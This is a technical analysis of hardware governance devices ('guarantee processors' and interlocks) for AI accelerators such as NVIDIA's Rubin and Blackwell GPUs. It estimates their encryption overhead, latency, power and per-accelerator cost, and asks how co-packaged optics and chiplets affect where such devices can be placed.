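Petrie and Aarne estimated what share of an H100's computing power it would take to encrypt each link with AES-GCM. AES-256 puts the data through 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they treat as roughly 50 operations per byte. They add half as much again for the tag, making 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit integer operations per second, so

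share = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15)

| Link | Bytes per second | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 × 10^9 | About 3% |
| HBM | 3,000 × 10^9 | About 11% |
| PCIe | 128 × 10^9 | About 0.5% |

The PCIe line of the published calculation contains a misprint. It uses the HBM figure of 3,000 × 10^9, which would give 11% again. The correct figure, 128 × 10^9, gives the 0.5% that Petrie and Aarne state, so the misprint doesn't affect their result.

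But the estimate is only a rough proxy. The H100 reaches 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second in its matrix units, which multiply and add blocks of numbers. AES replaces bytes using a table, moves them around and combines them with XOR, which matrix units are not built to do.

The proxy is weak, because the formula gives very different results for Rubin depending on which 8-bit operations are counted. The cloud company Spheron reproduces an NVIDIA table that gives Rubin only 0.25 × 10^15 8-bit integer operations per second. By that measure, encrypting NVLink would take 90% of the chip's computing power. Using Rubin's 17.5 × 10^15 8-bit floating-point operations per second gives 1.3%, even though encrypting a byte takes the same work in both cases.

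Running the encryption as ordinary GPU code is much slower than the 3% suggests. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, tried this because NVIDIA had not released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs. With four GPUs, each training step took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. That model exchanged its gradients in 142 operations per step, which required 1,704 rounds of encryption and authentication. Sending the gradients in larger bundles reduced the slowdown to 3.03 times. GPT-2 XL also ran with a batch size of one, so each step involved little arithmetic relative to the encryption.

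CPU cores are no better suited to the fastest links. Asad and Grunseid report a peak of nearly 14 GB/s per core, and at that rate a Rubin GPU's NVLink traffic would occupy more than 200 cores.

Dedicated circuits are therefore the realistic choice. A circuit with a separate stage for each AES round can finish one 16-byte block per clock cycle, or 16 GB/s at 1 GHz. About 190 of them, with matching circuits for the tags, could handle Rubin's 3 TB/s. They would take no computing power from the matrix units, but would need chip area, power and protected storage for keys. Blackwell GPUs already contain such hardware for NVLink, so the speed is achievable inside an accelerator. Building it into a separate chip is harder, because all the data must also enter and leave that chip.

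### Copying, encrypting, parsing and holding

Encryption is only one of the jobs an interlock might do, and it is not the hardest.

Copying the traffic is the simplest option, since an optical splitter can duplicate a signal without any electronics. But at 3 TB/s, a Rubin GPU's NVLink traffic would fill a memory as large as the GPU's own HBM in about a tenth of a second, so the guarantee processor would have to discard all but a small sample. Even a 1% sample would amount to 30 GB/s.

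Encryption applies the same steps to every byte, whatever the data means. Engineers can add identical circuits as links get faster, and the same circuits work whichever model is running.

Parsing means working out where each message begins, who sent it and what it contains. If every message were 4 KB, about 370 million would arrive each second in each direction, leaving 2.7 nanoseconds to parse each one. Smaller messages would leave less time. The active warden described earlier handles packet headers at 100 Gb/s, and Rubin's NVLink is 120 times as fast in each direction. Cliche and colleagues' content parser runs at 24 Mb/s, which is 500,000 times too slow. NVLink's private format would make parsing harder still.

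The hardest option is to hold traffic until the guarantee processor approves it, because the interlock must store the data in the meantime. On a Rubin GPU's NVLink, each microsecond of delay requires 1.5 MB of buffer in each direction. A chip with 100 MB of internal memory could hold one direction's traffic for about 67 microseconds. A millisecond of delay would require 1.5 GB in each direction, so the interlock would need external memory. It would have to write each byte to that memory and read it back, so holding traffic in both directions would take 6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, about twice that of an H100's HBM.

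Delays at the network, such as the few seconds' wait for outside data described earlier, are more manageable. Holding three seconds of incoming data at the full speed of a Rubin GPU's network connection would require a 675 GB buffer. Text and users' prompts normally arrive far more slowly, so a much smaller buffer might be enough if the interlock can tell outside data from traffic within the cluster.

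These differences are a reason to let simple circuits handle the data path, as Petrie and Aarne prefer, while the guarantee processor samples a buffer. To approve work before it runs, the processor should hold the short commands on the host link and let the bulk data through.

### Could one chip relay NVLink?

A separate relay on a scale-up link needs enough connections for both sides. Each lane of a fast link has circuits that send and receive a serial stream of bits. Converge Digest reports that NVIDIA's newest Ethernet switches use lanes of 200 Gb/s. NVLink's signalling may differ, but assuming the same lane speed gives a reasonable estimate of how many lanes the relay needs.

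Rubin's 12 Tb/s each way would take 60 lanes. The relay needs 60 lanes to the GPU and 60 to the switches, or 120 in total. For a Blackwell GPU, whose NVLink carries 1.8 TB/s counting both directions, the relay needs 72 lanes in total.

The largest switch chips have enough lanes. Wccftech lists a 102.4 Tb/s switch among the Rubin platform's chips, equivalent to 512 lanes at 200 Gb/s. One chip of that size could relay the traffic of four Rubin or seven Blackwell GPUs. A 72-GPU Rubin rack would need 18 of them, only to relay data that the rack's own switches already handle. Each would also need board space and wiring to the GPUs it guarded, in a rack that NVIDIA designed without room for it.

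FPGAs are further from being able to do this. AMD's Versal Premium chips, which are among the largest, have transceivers that run at up to 112 Gb/s and a total serial bandwidth of about 9 Tb/s. A relay for an H100 would need 7.2 Tb/s and might just fit, but one for a Rubin GPU would need 24 Tb/s and lanes nearly twice as fast as these transceivers support. A team could use an FPGA to test an interlock on PCIe or the network, but probably not on current NVLink.

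An interlock inside the GPU or the existing switch needs no additional lanes, because the data already passes through that chip. This is a strong practical reason to put it there, although doing so depends on NVIDIA's cooperation.

### How much do delays matter?

A simple model shows when an interlock would slow a job down:

time = delay + size / bandwidth

Asad and Grunseid measured a median delay of 3.7 microseconds (µs) for a short write from one B200 GPU to another, and 14.5 µs with confidential computing switched on. They found that confidential computing also reduced the bandwidth of large copies by about 11% when the GPUs' dedicated copy circuits moved the data, and by 18% when the ordinary compute units did.

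Encryption itself does not explain the extra 11 µs. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that confidential mode adds 10–15 µs to each small exchange on Blackwell and a similar 9–13 µs on Hopper, even though Hopper does not encrypt NVLink. They attribute the delay to set-up work in NVIDIA's firmware. An AES circuit with 14 stages would add only 14 nanoseconds at 1 GHz. If the receiver waits for the tag before releasing a 4 KB message, that adds about 0.16 µs on one of an H100's 18 NVLink connections.

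A simple relay can also add little delay. A retimer, which cleans up a weakened signal and sends it on, typically adds less than 0.1 µs, and a PCIe switch adds a little over 0.1 µs. FPGAs run at lower clock speeds, so 1 µs is a cautious assumption for a relay that does some processing. Each message would cross two interlocks, one at the sender and one at the receiver.

The next table applies the model to exchanges between Blackwell GPUs, at 900 GB/s each way. A 64 KB message is typical when a language model generates an answer for a few users, and 360 MB is the size of a tensor-parallel transfer in the Huawei model described earlier.

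| What the message passes through | 64 KB | 360 MB |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink alone | 3.8 µs | 404 µs |
| Two relays that add 0.1 µs each | 4.0 µs (5% longer) | 404 µs (0.05% longer) |
| Two relays that add 1 µs each | 5.8 µs (53% longer) | 406 µs (0.5% longer) |
| NVIDIA's confidential mode, as measured | 14.6 µs (3.9 times as long) | 464 µs (15% longer) |
| A relay limited to 800 Gb/s | 4.4 µs (15% longer) | 3,604 µs (8.9 times as long) |
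| A 1 ms wait for approval | 1,004 µs (266 times as long) | 1,404 µs (3.5 times as long) |

Added delay mainly slows small messages, while lost bandwidth mainly slows large ones. A device as fast as a current NIC would be adequate for the small exchange but far too slow for the large one. A delay of even a millisecond would be too long for both.

A collective operation, in which a group of accelerators combines its results, can involve several messages in sequence. In a ring all-reduce, each GPU passes partial sums to its neighbour until every GPU has the total. With eight GPUs this takes 14 steps, so if the message in each step passed through two relays that each added 1 µs, the whole operation would take 28 µs longer.

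The effect on users depends on how long the model takes to generate each token. Under tensor parallelism, the GPUs combine their results twice in each layer, or 200 times per token in a model with 100 layers. If each exchange takes a single step, 2 µs of extra delay adds 0.4 ms per token. That is about 1% of a 30 ms decoding step but 8% of a 5 ms one. With the 11 µs measured in confidential mode, the increases would be 7% and 43%. An interlock would therefore slow a fast service for a few users proportionally much more than a busy one that handles many requests together. In training, GPUs can often hide small delays by calculating while they communicate.

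### Power from energy per bit

An interlock's power use is roughly the number of bits it handles per second times the energy it uses per bit. One picojoule (pJ) per bit at 1 Tb/s is one watt, so each picojoule per bit adds 24 W on a Rubin GPU's NVLink.

A separate relay has to receive every bit and send it again. It is reasonable to assume that this takes 5 pJ per bit over the distances inside a rack, and that encryption in dedicated circuits takes 1 pJ per bit. The table uses these values, but actual chips could easily use half or twice as much.

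| Link | Traffic in both directions | Encryption only, 1 pJ per bit | Separate relay with encryption, 6 pJ per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin network connection | 3.6 Tb/s | 4 W | 22 W |
| H100 NVLink | 7.2 Tb/s | 7 W | 43 W |
| Blackwell NVLink | 14.4 Tb/s | 14 W | 86 W |
| Rubin NVLink | 24 Tb/s | 24 W | 144 W |

Petrie and Aarne's estimate can be used to check the encryption figure. They treat the 3% for NVLink as a share of energy too, and 3.4% of an H100's 700 W is about 24 W, or 3.3 pJ per bit. Dedicated circuits should be more efficient, but if they were not, encrypting a Rubin GPU's NVLink would take about 80 W instead of 24 W.

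Most of the power in a separate relay goes into moving data on and off the chip. A relay would add about 7% to the 1,200 W of a Blackwell B200. In a Rubin rack, 72 relays would use about 10 kW. Any heat released inside a secure enclosure would have to get out through its walls. A guarantee processor in a NIC avoids most of this extra power, because the NIC already receives and sends the data.

Spot checks also use power. Repeating 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's work would take about 6 W at the GPU's own efficiency. A small, auditable processor would probably be less efficient, perhaps much less, which is another reason to accept a lower checking rate.

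### What have confidential-computing tests measured?

Confidential computing is the closest existing test of how much overhead encrypted links add in practice, because researchers can run the same job with it on and off.

Early results for single GPUs were encouraging. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that inference on an H100 lost 4–8% of its throughput. The loss shrank as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on an H200. Tests on Blackwell show a much wider range of losses.

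| Test | Hardware and job | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, 8-billion-weight model, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, 72-billion-weight model, adapted software | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, 229-billion-weight model, adapted software | About 3% with long answers, 14% with short ones |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, 397-billion-weight model, adapted software | 1.0–7.5% |
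| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s, Kimi K2.6, standard software | 30–48% while generating text |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training models of 41 and 43 billion weights | 10–12%, or 19% for the first model with 8-bit numbers |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B | 21% for all weights, 30% for LoRA |

All three groups have a commercial interest in confidential computing, and NVIDIA's figures are the most favourable for a large model across many loads. NVIDIA also left SGLang's symmetric-memory option out of the baseline. This option can speed up exchanges between GPUs, so leaving it out may make the loss look smaller. Asad and Grunseid's table gives a 10% loss of bandwidth for two collective operations, but the speeds beside it imply losses of 16% and 13%.

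Software explains much of the range. On one B200, confidential mode raised the time for each kernel launch from 3.45 to 15.7 µs, and a simplified decoding step with 181 launches went from 2.6 to 6.4 ms. When the GPU replayed the whole step as one recorded sequence, the step took 2.5 ms without confidential mode and 2.6 ms with it. Standard SGLang, a program for serving models, also made the CPU wait for each new token to come back before preparing the next step. Moving that wait to a separate thread removed most of the slowdown.

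An interlock that checked every launch would add a similar fixed delay to each command, so this result probably applies there too. It also suggests how much work each approval should cover. If each check took 12 µs, one approval every millisecond would add about 1% to the running time, which seems workable.

The slowdown in moving data between CPU and GPU is a less useful guide to an interlock's overhead. Verma and Drean found that the usual fast path on a B300 fell from 55.7 GB/s to between 4 and 11 GB/s. A CPU core encrypts the data in software and copies it through a bounce buffer, and Asad and Grunseid found that using more threads did not help. An interlock with encryption hardware in the path would need neither the software encryption nor the extra copy, and newer systems that encrypt PCIe in hardware should also avoid both.

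The tests are more directly relevant to exchanges between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole loss in training to these exchanges, and its size depends on how developers divide the model. In one test that split part of each layer across two GPUs, the loss grew from 9% to 14.5% as inputs went from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. In another, which kept that part of each layer on one GPU, the loss fell from 11% to 2%. Using four GPUs instead of eight for the 229-billion-weight model halved the loss to 1.5% and still delivered 94% of the throughput. Developers could adapt to an interlock in the same way, though the fastest arrangement without an interlock might not be the fastest with one.

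Asad and Grunseid conclude that confidential computing does not increase energy use, but their figures support this only for well-adapted software. In the standard SGLang test at the highest load, confidential computing reduced the GPU's power from 687 to 543 W and its output from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, so energy per token rose by 29%. These readings leave out the CPU, which does the encryption for the host link.

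None of these benchmarks goes beyond eight GPUs in one server. Traffic between servers is a harder case. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks a NIC's direct access to GPU memory, so data has to travel through the CPUs at both ends. A guarantee processor in the NIC would have to restore the direct route, or large training runs would lose far more than 10%.

The benchmarks also cover only encryption and its set-up, whereas a guarantee processor would also parse messages, attach operation logs and recompute samples. A plausible first guess is that a version that encrypts in existing hardware and checks samples off the data path would lose a few per cent of performance for inference and 10–20% for large training runs. A version that must approve each message before releasing it would be far slower on NVLink, however fast its encryption.

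## What would it cost per accelerator?

Nobody appears to have published an audited price for a guarantee processor. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues thought that manufacturers could probably make one cheaply relative to the accelerator, and saw no major reason to expect a high marginal cost for enclosures. They were also building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit. The AI processor accounted for most of that, so everything else would cost less than $2,500. But the prototype was not meant to meet all of their security requirements, and its budget is of little use for estimating the cost of a device for an NVL72 rack.

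Later work does not give a cost per accelerator either. Petrie and Aarne give a development budget but no unit price. US lawmakers have considered a bill that would make exporters of AI chips adopt security mechanisms such as audits or location trackers. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million over six years, mainly for ten extra staff, but gives no cost per chip. CBO does not count new licence conditions as a mandate on industry, because exporters already need a licence that the government is free to refuse. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would require a study of what the mechanisms might cost.

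The figures below are therefore rough estimates. Accelerator, circuit board and building costs come from published sources. Prices for security chips, FPGAs and custom chips are assumptions, because makers seldom publish what large buyers pay.

### How much extra cost would be acceptable?

Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept a cost increase of 1–2% in typical scenarios, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with high-level support. To turn these percentages into dollars, we need the price of an accelerator.

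Morgan Stanley estimates that NVIDIA charges large cloud companies $55,000 for each Rubin GPU and about $7.8 million for a whole rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485 percent*. The rack price is about $108,000 per GPU. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* (2026) says that these are outside estimates of what cloud companies pay, and that NVIDIA's own costs are probably much lower. Another bank, Bernstein, expects a rack to cost $9.1 million, or $126,000 per GPU, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*.

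| Acceptable increase | On a $55,000 GPU | On a $108,000 share of a rack |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2%, typical scenarios | $550–1,100 | $1,080–2,160 |
| 5%, if regulation requires it | $2,750 | $5,400 |
| 20%, with high-level support | $11,000 | $21,600 |

The share of a rack is the better basis because Petrie and Aarne's requirement concerns the total cost of a data centre, and because the $55,000 seems to leave out the GPU's memory. The main components in Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* add up to $6.14 million, which matches the cost of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and $2 million of memory counted separately.

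Rising accelerator prices make a fixed extra cost easier to accept. The previous rack, the GB300 NVL72, costs about $4 million, or $56,000 per GPU. Adding a $1,000 device for each GPU would raise the price of that rack by 1.8% and the price of a Rubin rack by 0.9%.

### Development

Petrie and Aarne outline a programme costing $10 million to $100 million to produce a working flexHEG with a tamper-evident enclosure, an interlock in the NIC and automatic checks. That is $10 to $100 per accelerator if spread over a million accelerators, or $100 to $1,000 if spread over 100,000.

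A million devices is plausible if most new accelerators would carry one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, and warns that one device per chip would mean producing and installing millions of devices. A retrofit for one country's existing chips might reach only the smaller number.

Petrie and Aarne's staffing estimates give a rough check on the budget. CBO allows $240,000 a year for each export-control official. Chip engineers also need design software and laboratories, so the table is based on an assumed $400,000 a year for each engineer.

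| Work | Person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 | $0.8–4 million |
| Study of existing NICs | 2–4 | $0.8–1.6 million |
| Design of the guarantee processor | 10–40 | $4–16 million |
| Language for describing workloads, and checks on each operation | About 20 | $8 million |
| Tools that translate kernels into that language | About 4 | $1.6 million |
| Checks of whole workloads against the rules | 14 or more | $5.6 million or more |
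| Total | 52–92 or more | $21–37 million or more |

This falls within the budget and leaves some money for integration, test chips and outside attempts to break the system. The processor design could be the largest item, but at the low end of the estimates the software costs far more.

### Power and lost time

A device that draws 50 watts for five years uses 2,190 kWh. At an assumed $0.08 per kWh, the electricity costs about $175.

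The owner also has to build enough power and cooling capacity to run the device. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites an estimate of $11.7 million per megawatt for data centres. At that rate, 50 watts of capacity costs $585, more than three times as much as the electricity. Capacity and electricity together cost about $15 per watt. This figure is somewhat too high, because a building normally outlasts its first accelerators. Five years is a common planning figure for the hardware, and Lenovo Press (2026) uses it in a study of the cost of running AI models.

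According to Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), a GB300 rack draws 132–140 kW. Adding 50 watts per GPU would raise that by about 2.7%. A site that could not get more power would have to run fewer accelerators.

Slowdowns usually cost more than power. If an accelerator runs 1% slower, the owner needs about 1% more accelerators to do the same work. That costs $400 for a $40,000 accelerator and $1,080 for a $108,000 share of a Rubin rack, before counting the building and electricity.

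Stoppages have the same effect. If a faulty guarantee processor stopped a large training run for ten minutes a day, every accelerator in the run would lose 0.7% of its time, worth about $750 over the life of a Rubin rack. Spending a few hundred dollars more per unit on reliability could easily be worthwhile.

### Estimates for four versions

The simplest version needs no new parts, only new firmware for a NIC already in the rack. Every NVIDIA Vera Rubin rack includes ConnectX-9 NICs and BlueField-4 data processing units. The estimate allows for a 1% slowdown and 5 watts for extra encryption and checking.

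The second version is a small security chip beside the data path. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a separate governance processor needs much less performance than an AI chip, so it can be cheap. The estimate assumes $100 for the chip and its supporting parts, 5 watts, and a 0.1% slowdown from reading the accelerator's memory. Mujtaba estimates that the circuit boards in a Rubin rack cost $116,730, or about $1,620 per GPU, and a 5% increase in that cost would add about $80 per GPU.

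An FPGA relay on the host link would suit servers that use PCIe, so the baseline here is a PCIe server at an assumed $40,000 per accelerator. The estimate also assumes a $5,000 FPGA, $500 for its board and connectors, 50 watts of power and a 2% slowdown.

The last version is a custom chip that relays NVLink traffic. By the previous section's estimates, a chip as large as the biggest network switches could serve four Rubin GPUs, and relaying and encrypting the traffic would take 144 watts per GPU. If the chip costs $10,000, each GPU's share is $2,500. The new wiring might double the cost of the circuit boards, which would add another $1,620. The cost estimate also assumes $500 million to design such a large chip and a 5% slowdown.

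The table charges each version $50 million for the general development programme and spreads all development over a million accelerators.

| Cost per accelerator | Firmware on a NIC | Security chip beside the path | FPGA on the host link | Custom chip on NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | $0 | $100 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Board changes | $0 | $80 | $500 | $1,620 |
| Development | $50 | $50 | $50 | $550 |
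| Power over five years | $76 | $76 | $760 | $2,190 |
| Lost performance | $1,080 | $108 | $800 | $5,400 |
| Total | About $1,210 | About $410 | About $7,110 | About $12,260 |
| Share of the hardware's price | 1.1% | 0.4% | 18% | 11% |
| Total if only 100,000 are made | About $1,660 | About $860 | About $7,560 | About $17,210 |

By these estimates, the first two versions stay within the 1–2% cost increase that developers might accept in typical scenarios. The other two add more than 5% and would need the kind of high-level support that Petrie and Aarne associate with a 20% increase.

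The cheaper versions also cover less traffic or rely on readings an owner might forge, so a treaty between rivals might need an expensive version or an interlock built into the accelerator.

The totals leave out the secure enclosure, installation, inspections and any licence fee for NVLink. An enclosure around a whole rack might add little, since even a $50,000 one would cost only about $700 per GPU. Enclosures for individual accelerators would each need their own sensors, battery and cooling connections.

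Some of these costs also fall if several accelerators share a device. One security module could serve the four GPUs in a tray. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that one simple sensor per rack might be enough if the parties accept larger errors. Even a $5,000 sensor would then cost about $70 per GPU.

### FPGA or custom chip?

Developing a custom chip is expensive. The designers have to test the circuits thoroughly and pay a factory for a set of masks, which carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. A serious mistake can require new masks and delay the chip by months. After that, each chip is fairly cheap to make.

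An FPGA's manufacturer has already paid these costs and spreads them over many customers. A team can buy a few FPGAs, load its own design and correct mistakes by loading a new one. But the switches and wiring that make the chip reconfigurable take up space and use power, so an FPGA costs more per unit than a custom chip that does the same job.

The number of units at which a custom chip becomes cheaper is

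break-even volume = extra development cost / saving per unit

Suppose a custom relay for the host link costs $50 million more to develop than an FPGA version, and each chip then costs $300 instead of $5,000. The break-even volume is $50 million / $4,700, or about 10,600 units. If large buyers could get the FPGA for $1,500, the break-even volume would be about 41,700 units.

For a trial with 1,000 accelerators, the FPGAs would cost $5 million and the custom design $50.3 million. For a million accelerators, the FPGAs would cost $5 billion and the custom design $350 million. A custom chip that drew 15 watts would also save on power. With these figures, the host-link version would cost about $1,930 per accelerator, down from $7,110. That is 4.8% of the hardware's price, just within what developers might accept under regulation.

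FPGAs could still be useful after the first trials, since the link standards and the rules may change. According to EEJournal, ElastixAI, which runs AI models on FPGAs, promotes them as a way to avoid the multi-year lag of custom silicon. The company has a commercial interest in that argument, but it applies well to a security device that may need a new design every few years. FPGAs may also be easier for outsiders to audit, which could justify some extra cost in an agreement between states.

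Large companies sometimes use FPGAs in great numbers. *In-Network Memory Access* (2025) notes that researchers and companies, including Microsoft, widely use FPGA-based smart NICs, and that few smart NICs use custom chips. A guarantee processor might share an FPGA with other work, as encryption does in Microsoft's Catapult servers, but auditors would then have more to examine.

FPGAs are too slow for a Rubin GPU's NVLink, so that version needs a custom chip even for a small deployment. At 1,000 units, the $500 million design would cost $500,000 per accelerator. Developers would therefore need large orders, or a government willing to pay for the design, before they could start.

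### Which cost dominates?

With firmware on a NIC, lost performance makes up about 90% of the total cost. The cost of parts is fairly certain because the NICs are already there, but nobody appears to have measured the slowdown. If it were 3% instead of 1%, the total would rise to about $3,370, or 3.1% of the hardware's price.

For the small security chip, no one cost dominates at a million units, but development makes up more than half of the total at 100,000 units. This is the most reliable of the four estimates, because even if every item cost three times as much, the total at a million units would be about $1,240, or 1.1%. The doubt is whether the readings are trustworthy enough to be worth buying.

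The FPGA accounts for 70% of the cost of the host-link relay, and its price is uncertain. Even if the FPGA were free, the board, power, development and slowdown would cost about $2,110, slightly more than 5% of a $40,000 accelerator. A discount on the FPGA would therefore not be enough to make this version cheap, and the relay would also have to use less power or delay fewer commands.

For the NVLink chip, lost performance is the largest cost at a million units, but at 100,000 units development costs slightly more. The estimate for lost performance is the least certain. With a 1% slowdown, the total would be about $7,940, or 7%. With a 15% slowdown, it would be about $23,060, or 21%, which is more than Petrie and Aarne think developers would accept even with high-level support. Ansari wrote in April that no published work had addressed how much performance is lost when all of an accelerator's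 traffic passes through a guarantee processor.

The small chip suggested earlier, which could supply keys to the encryption circuits NVIDIA already builds into its GPUs, might cost less than $1,000 per accelerator, including parts, power and development. But if large training runs slowed by 10–20%, as current tests of confidential computing suggest they could, the lost performance would be worth another $10,800 to $21,600 per accelerator. Measuring the slowdown on real training jobs would therefore improve these estimates much more than getting exact prices for the parts.

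## Will optical links and multi-die packages leave room for it?

A separate relay or tap needs a link that someone outside the chip maker can reach. Such links are becoming rarer because chip makers are moving connections from the circuit board into the sealed package.

### Why links are leaving the circuit board

An electrical signal weakens as it travels along a copper trace, especially at higher frequencies. Every 10 decibels (dB) of loss is a tenfold drop in the signal's power. NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* gives a loss of up to 22 dB for a 200 Gb/s signal traveling from a switch chip through the board and connectors to an optical module. At 22 dB, less than 1% of the signal's power reaches the module, which then needs a processor that uses a lot of power to clean up the data.

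Meanwhile, the links have to carry more data. Chen (2026) reports in *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave* that NVIDIA plans to raise the bandwidth of a rack from about 130 TB/s in the Blackwell generation to over 1,000 TB/s in Feynman, due in 2028. Faster wires would be the simplest way to raise it, but Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) write in *Nvidia* that the company has been unable to double the speed of each electrical lane again, from 224 to 448 Gb/s. Adding wires instead takes up more of the chip's edge, which is already crowded.

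Some copper links are also bypassing the traces in circuit boards. In Kyber, NVIDIA's next rack design, the switch chips are too far from the board that joins them to the GPUs for ordinary traces, so copper cables carry the signals above the switch chips' board. NVIDIA is considering attaching these cables directly to the switch chip's package.

### What co-packaged optics removes

In an ordinary optical switch, data leaves the chip as an electrical signal and becomes light in a pluggable module at the edge of the box. Co-packaged optics moves this conversion into an optical engine, a small stack of electronic and optical chips inside the switch's package, so the fibre connects directly to the package. Signal loss falls to about 4 dB, which leaves 40% of the signal's power, and NVIDIA now puts power use at 5 W per port instead of 25 W.

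The module slot would have been a convenient place for a guarantee processor because it has a standard shape, supplies power, and is where the data arrives in electrical form. A company could in principle build a module with an encryption chip inside, and operators could install it like any other. A switch with co-packaged optics has no such slot. In NVIDIA's InfiniBand version, Quantum-X, the optical engines sit in sockets, so another company might one day supply different ones with NVIDIA's help, but in the Ethernet version, Spectrum-X, NVIDIA solders them down.

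The rack end of the cable has changed less than the switch end. In NVIDIA's demonstration of Quantum-X, the switch connects to GB300 racks through pluggable modules, so a security module could still go at the rack.

The fibre between them is also still accessible. A splitter can copy the light if the link has enough to spare, but a relay has to convert the light to electrical signals and back, so it needs optics on both sides. A Spectrum-X switch carries 102.4 Tb/s and replaces 64 pluggable modules, which works out to 1.6 Tb/s per module. If each module uses 25 W, the optics of a relay for one Rubin GPU's network traffic would use about 56 W. For an optical link as fast as the GPU's NVLink, they would use 375 W, or 75 W if the relay had its own co-packaged optics. Patel and colleagues say that the cost of pluggable optics helped make an earlier 576-GPU NVLink design uneconomic, and relays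 would double the number of modules.

The lasers offer a cruder form of control. They sit in replaceable modules outside the switch package, and each module supplies light for 32 of a Quantum-X switch's 576 outgoing lanes, or eight ports at 800 Gb/s. A guarantee processor in the laser module could cut off all eight ports at once without handling any data. But it would get no information about the traffic, and an owner could replace the module with an ordinary one unless an enclosure prevented it.

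### What ships and what is only planned

Scale-out switches with co-packaged optics are already in use. Lambda, a cloud company, has used them to connect more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in Quebec (Rojas, 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*). The companies announced this on 16 November and describe it as the first large deployment to run production AI work. NVIDIA announced full production of its Spectrum-X version on 14 August (东方财富网, 2026, *英伟达官宣CPO交换机全面量产！硅光新时代来了？*).

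NVLink still runs over copper inside the rack. Chief executive Jensen Huang said in NVIDIA's March keynote (*Transcript*, 2026) that Feynman would be the first generation to "scale up with both copper and co-packaged optics". Patel and colleagues expect copper within each Feynman rack and optics between racks, but they note that Huang also told analysts the largest system would be "all CPO" (co-packaged optics).

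The timetable is in dispute. In July the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, which also published the work by Patel and colleagues, reported that the Kyber rack had slipped to 2028. 龙, in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, explains that the rack depends on a 78-layer circuit board that is extremely hard to make. SemiAnalysis also reported that NVIDIA had cancelled the version of its Rubin Ultra GPU with four compute dies and kept the one with two. Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, reports that NVIDIA denied the delay and said its plans had not changed.

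Optics on the accelerator itself are further away. In October NVIDIA showed a prototype that places the optical engine on the interposer, the slice of silicon that carries and connects the compute dies. *Nvidia unveils OOI CPO prototype for post-2028 AI needs* (Liang, 2026) describes it as a technology for after 2028.

| NVIDIA product | Where the co-packaged optics are | Status in December 2026 |
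|---|---|---|
| Quantum-X Photonics, 144 ports at 800 Gb/s | Scale-out switch | Available; Lambda's switches have the same number of ports |
| Spectrum-X Photonics, 128 or 512 ports at 800 Gb/s | Scale-out switch | In full production |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | None on NVLink | In full production |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144, in a Kyber rack | None on NVLink | Announced; possibly delayed to 2028 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576, eight racks | NVLink switches, for links between racks | Announced; SemiAnalysis expects a delay or small volumes |
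| Feynman NVL1152, eight Kyber racks | NVLink switches, and perhaps links within the rack | Planned for 2028 |
| Optics on the interposer | Beside the compute dies | Prototype |

Other companies' plans may differ, but NVIDIA's matter most for a retrofit because its GPUs are so widely used.

### Chiplets and UCIe

The wires between dies in one package are at most a few millimetres long, so designers can use thousands of them in parallel with little signal loss and little energy per bit. The two dies of a Blackwell GPU exchange data this way at 10 TB/s, more than five times the speed of the GPU's NVLink connection, and no device outside the package can reach those wires.

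Other parts of the server can move into the package too. AMD's MI300A, for example, combines CPU and GPU chiplets, so the connection between them never crosses a circuit board. Intel's Gaudi 3 accelerator has built-in Ethernet ports, so it does not need a separate NIC. According to Jon Peddie Research, Feynman will go further by stacking GPU dies, which leaves no gap between them for anything else.

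Chip makers originally designed their own links between dies. In 2022, Intel, AMD, Arm, TSMC and others launched a shared standard, Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe). It defines the electrical signals and the layout of the contacts, and it can carry existing protocols such as PCIe. In its densest form, one UCIe module has 64 lanes in each direction and reaches about 2 mm. At 32 Gb/s per lane, a module carries 256 GB/s each way. A chiplet that relayed all of a Rubin GPU's NVLink traffic would need six modules facing the GPU and another six facing outwards. The 2025 version of the standard doubles the top speed, which would halve the number of modules needed.

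However, even with UCIe, the accelerator's designer decides which chiplets go in the package and can still connect them with a private link.

### Which positions lose and which gain

These changes affect some positions for a guarantee processor much more than others.

| Position | Effect of optical links | Effect of multi-die packages |
|---|---|---|
| Relay on the host link | Little so far | Impossible once the CPU and accelerator share a package |
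| Relay on the scale-up links | Possible on fibres, but expensive | None of the traffic between dies is within reach |
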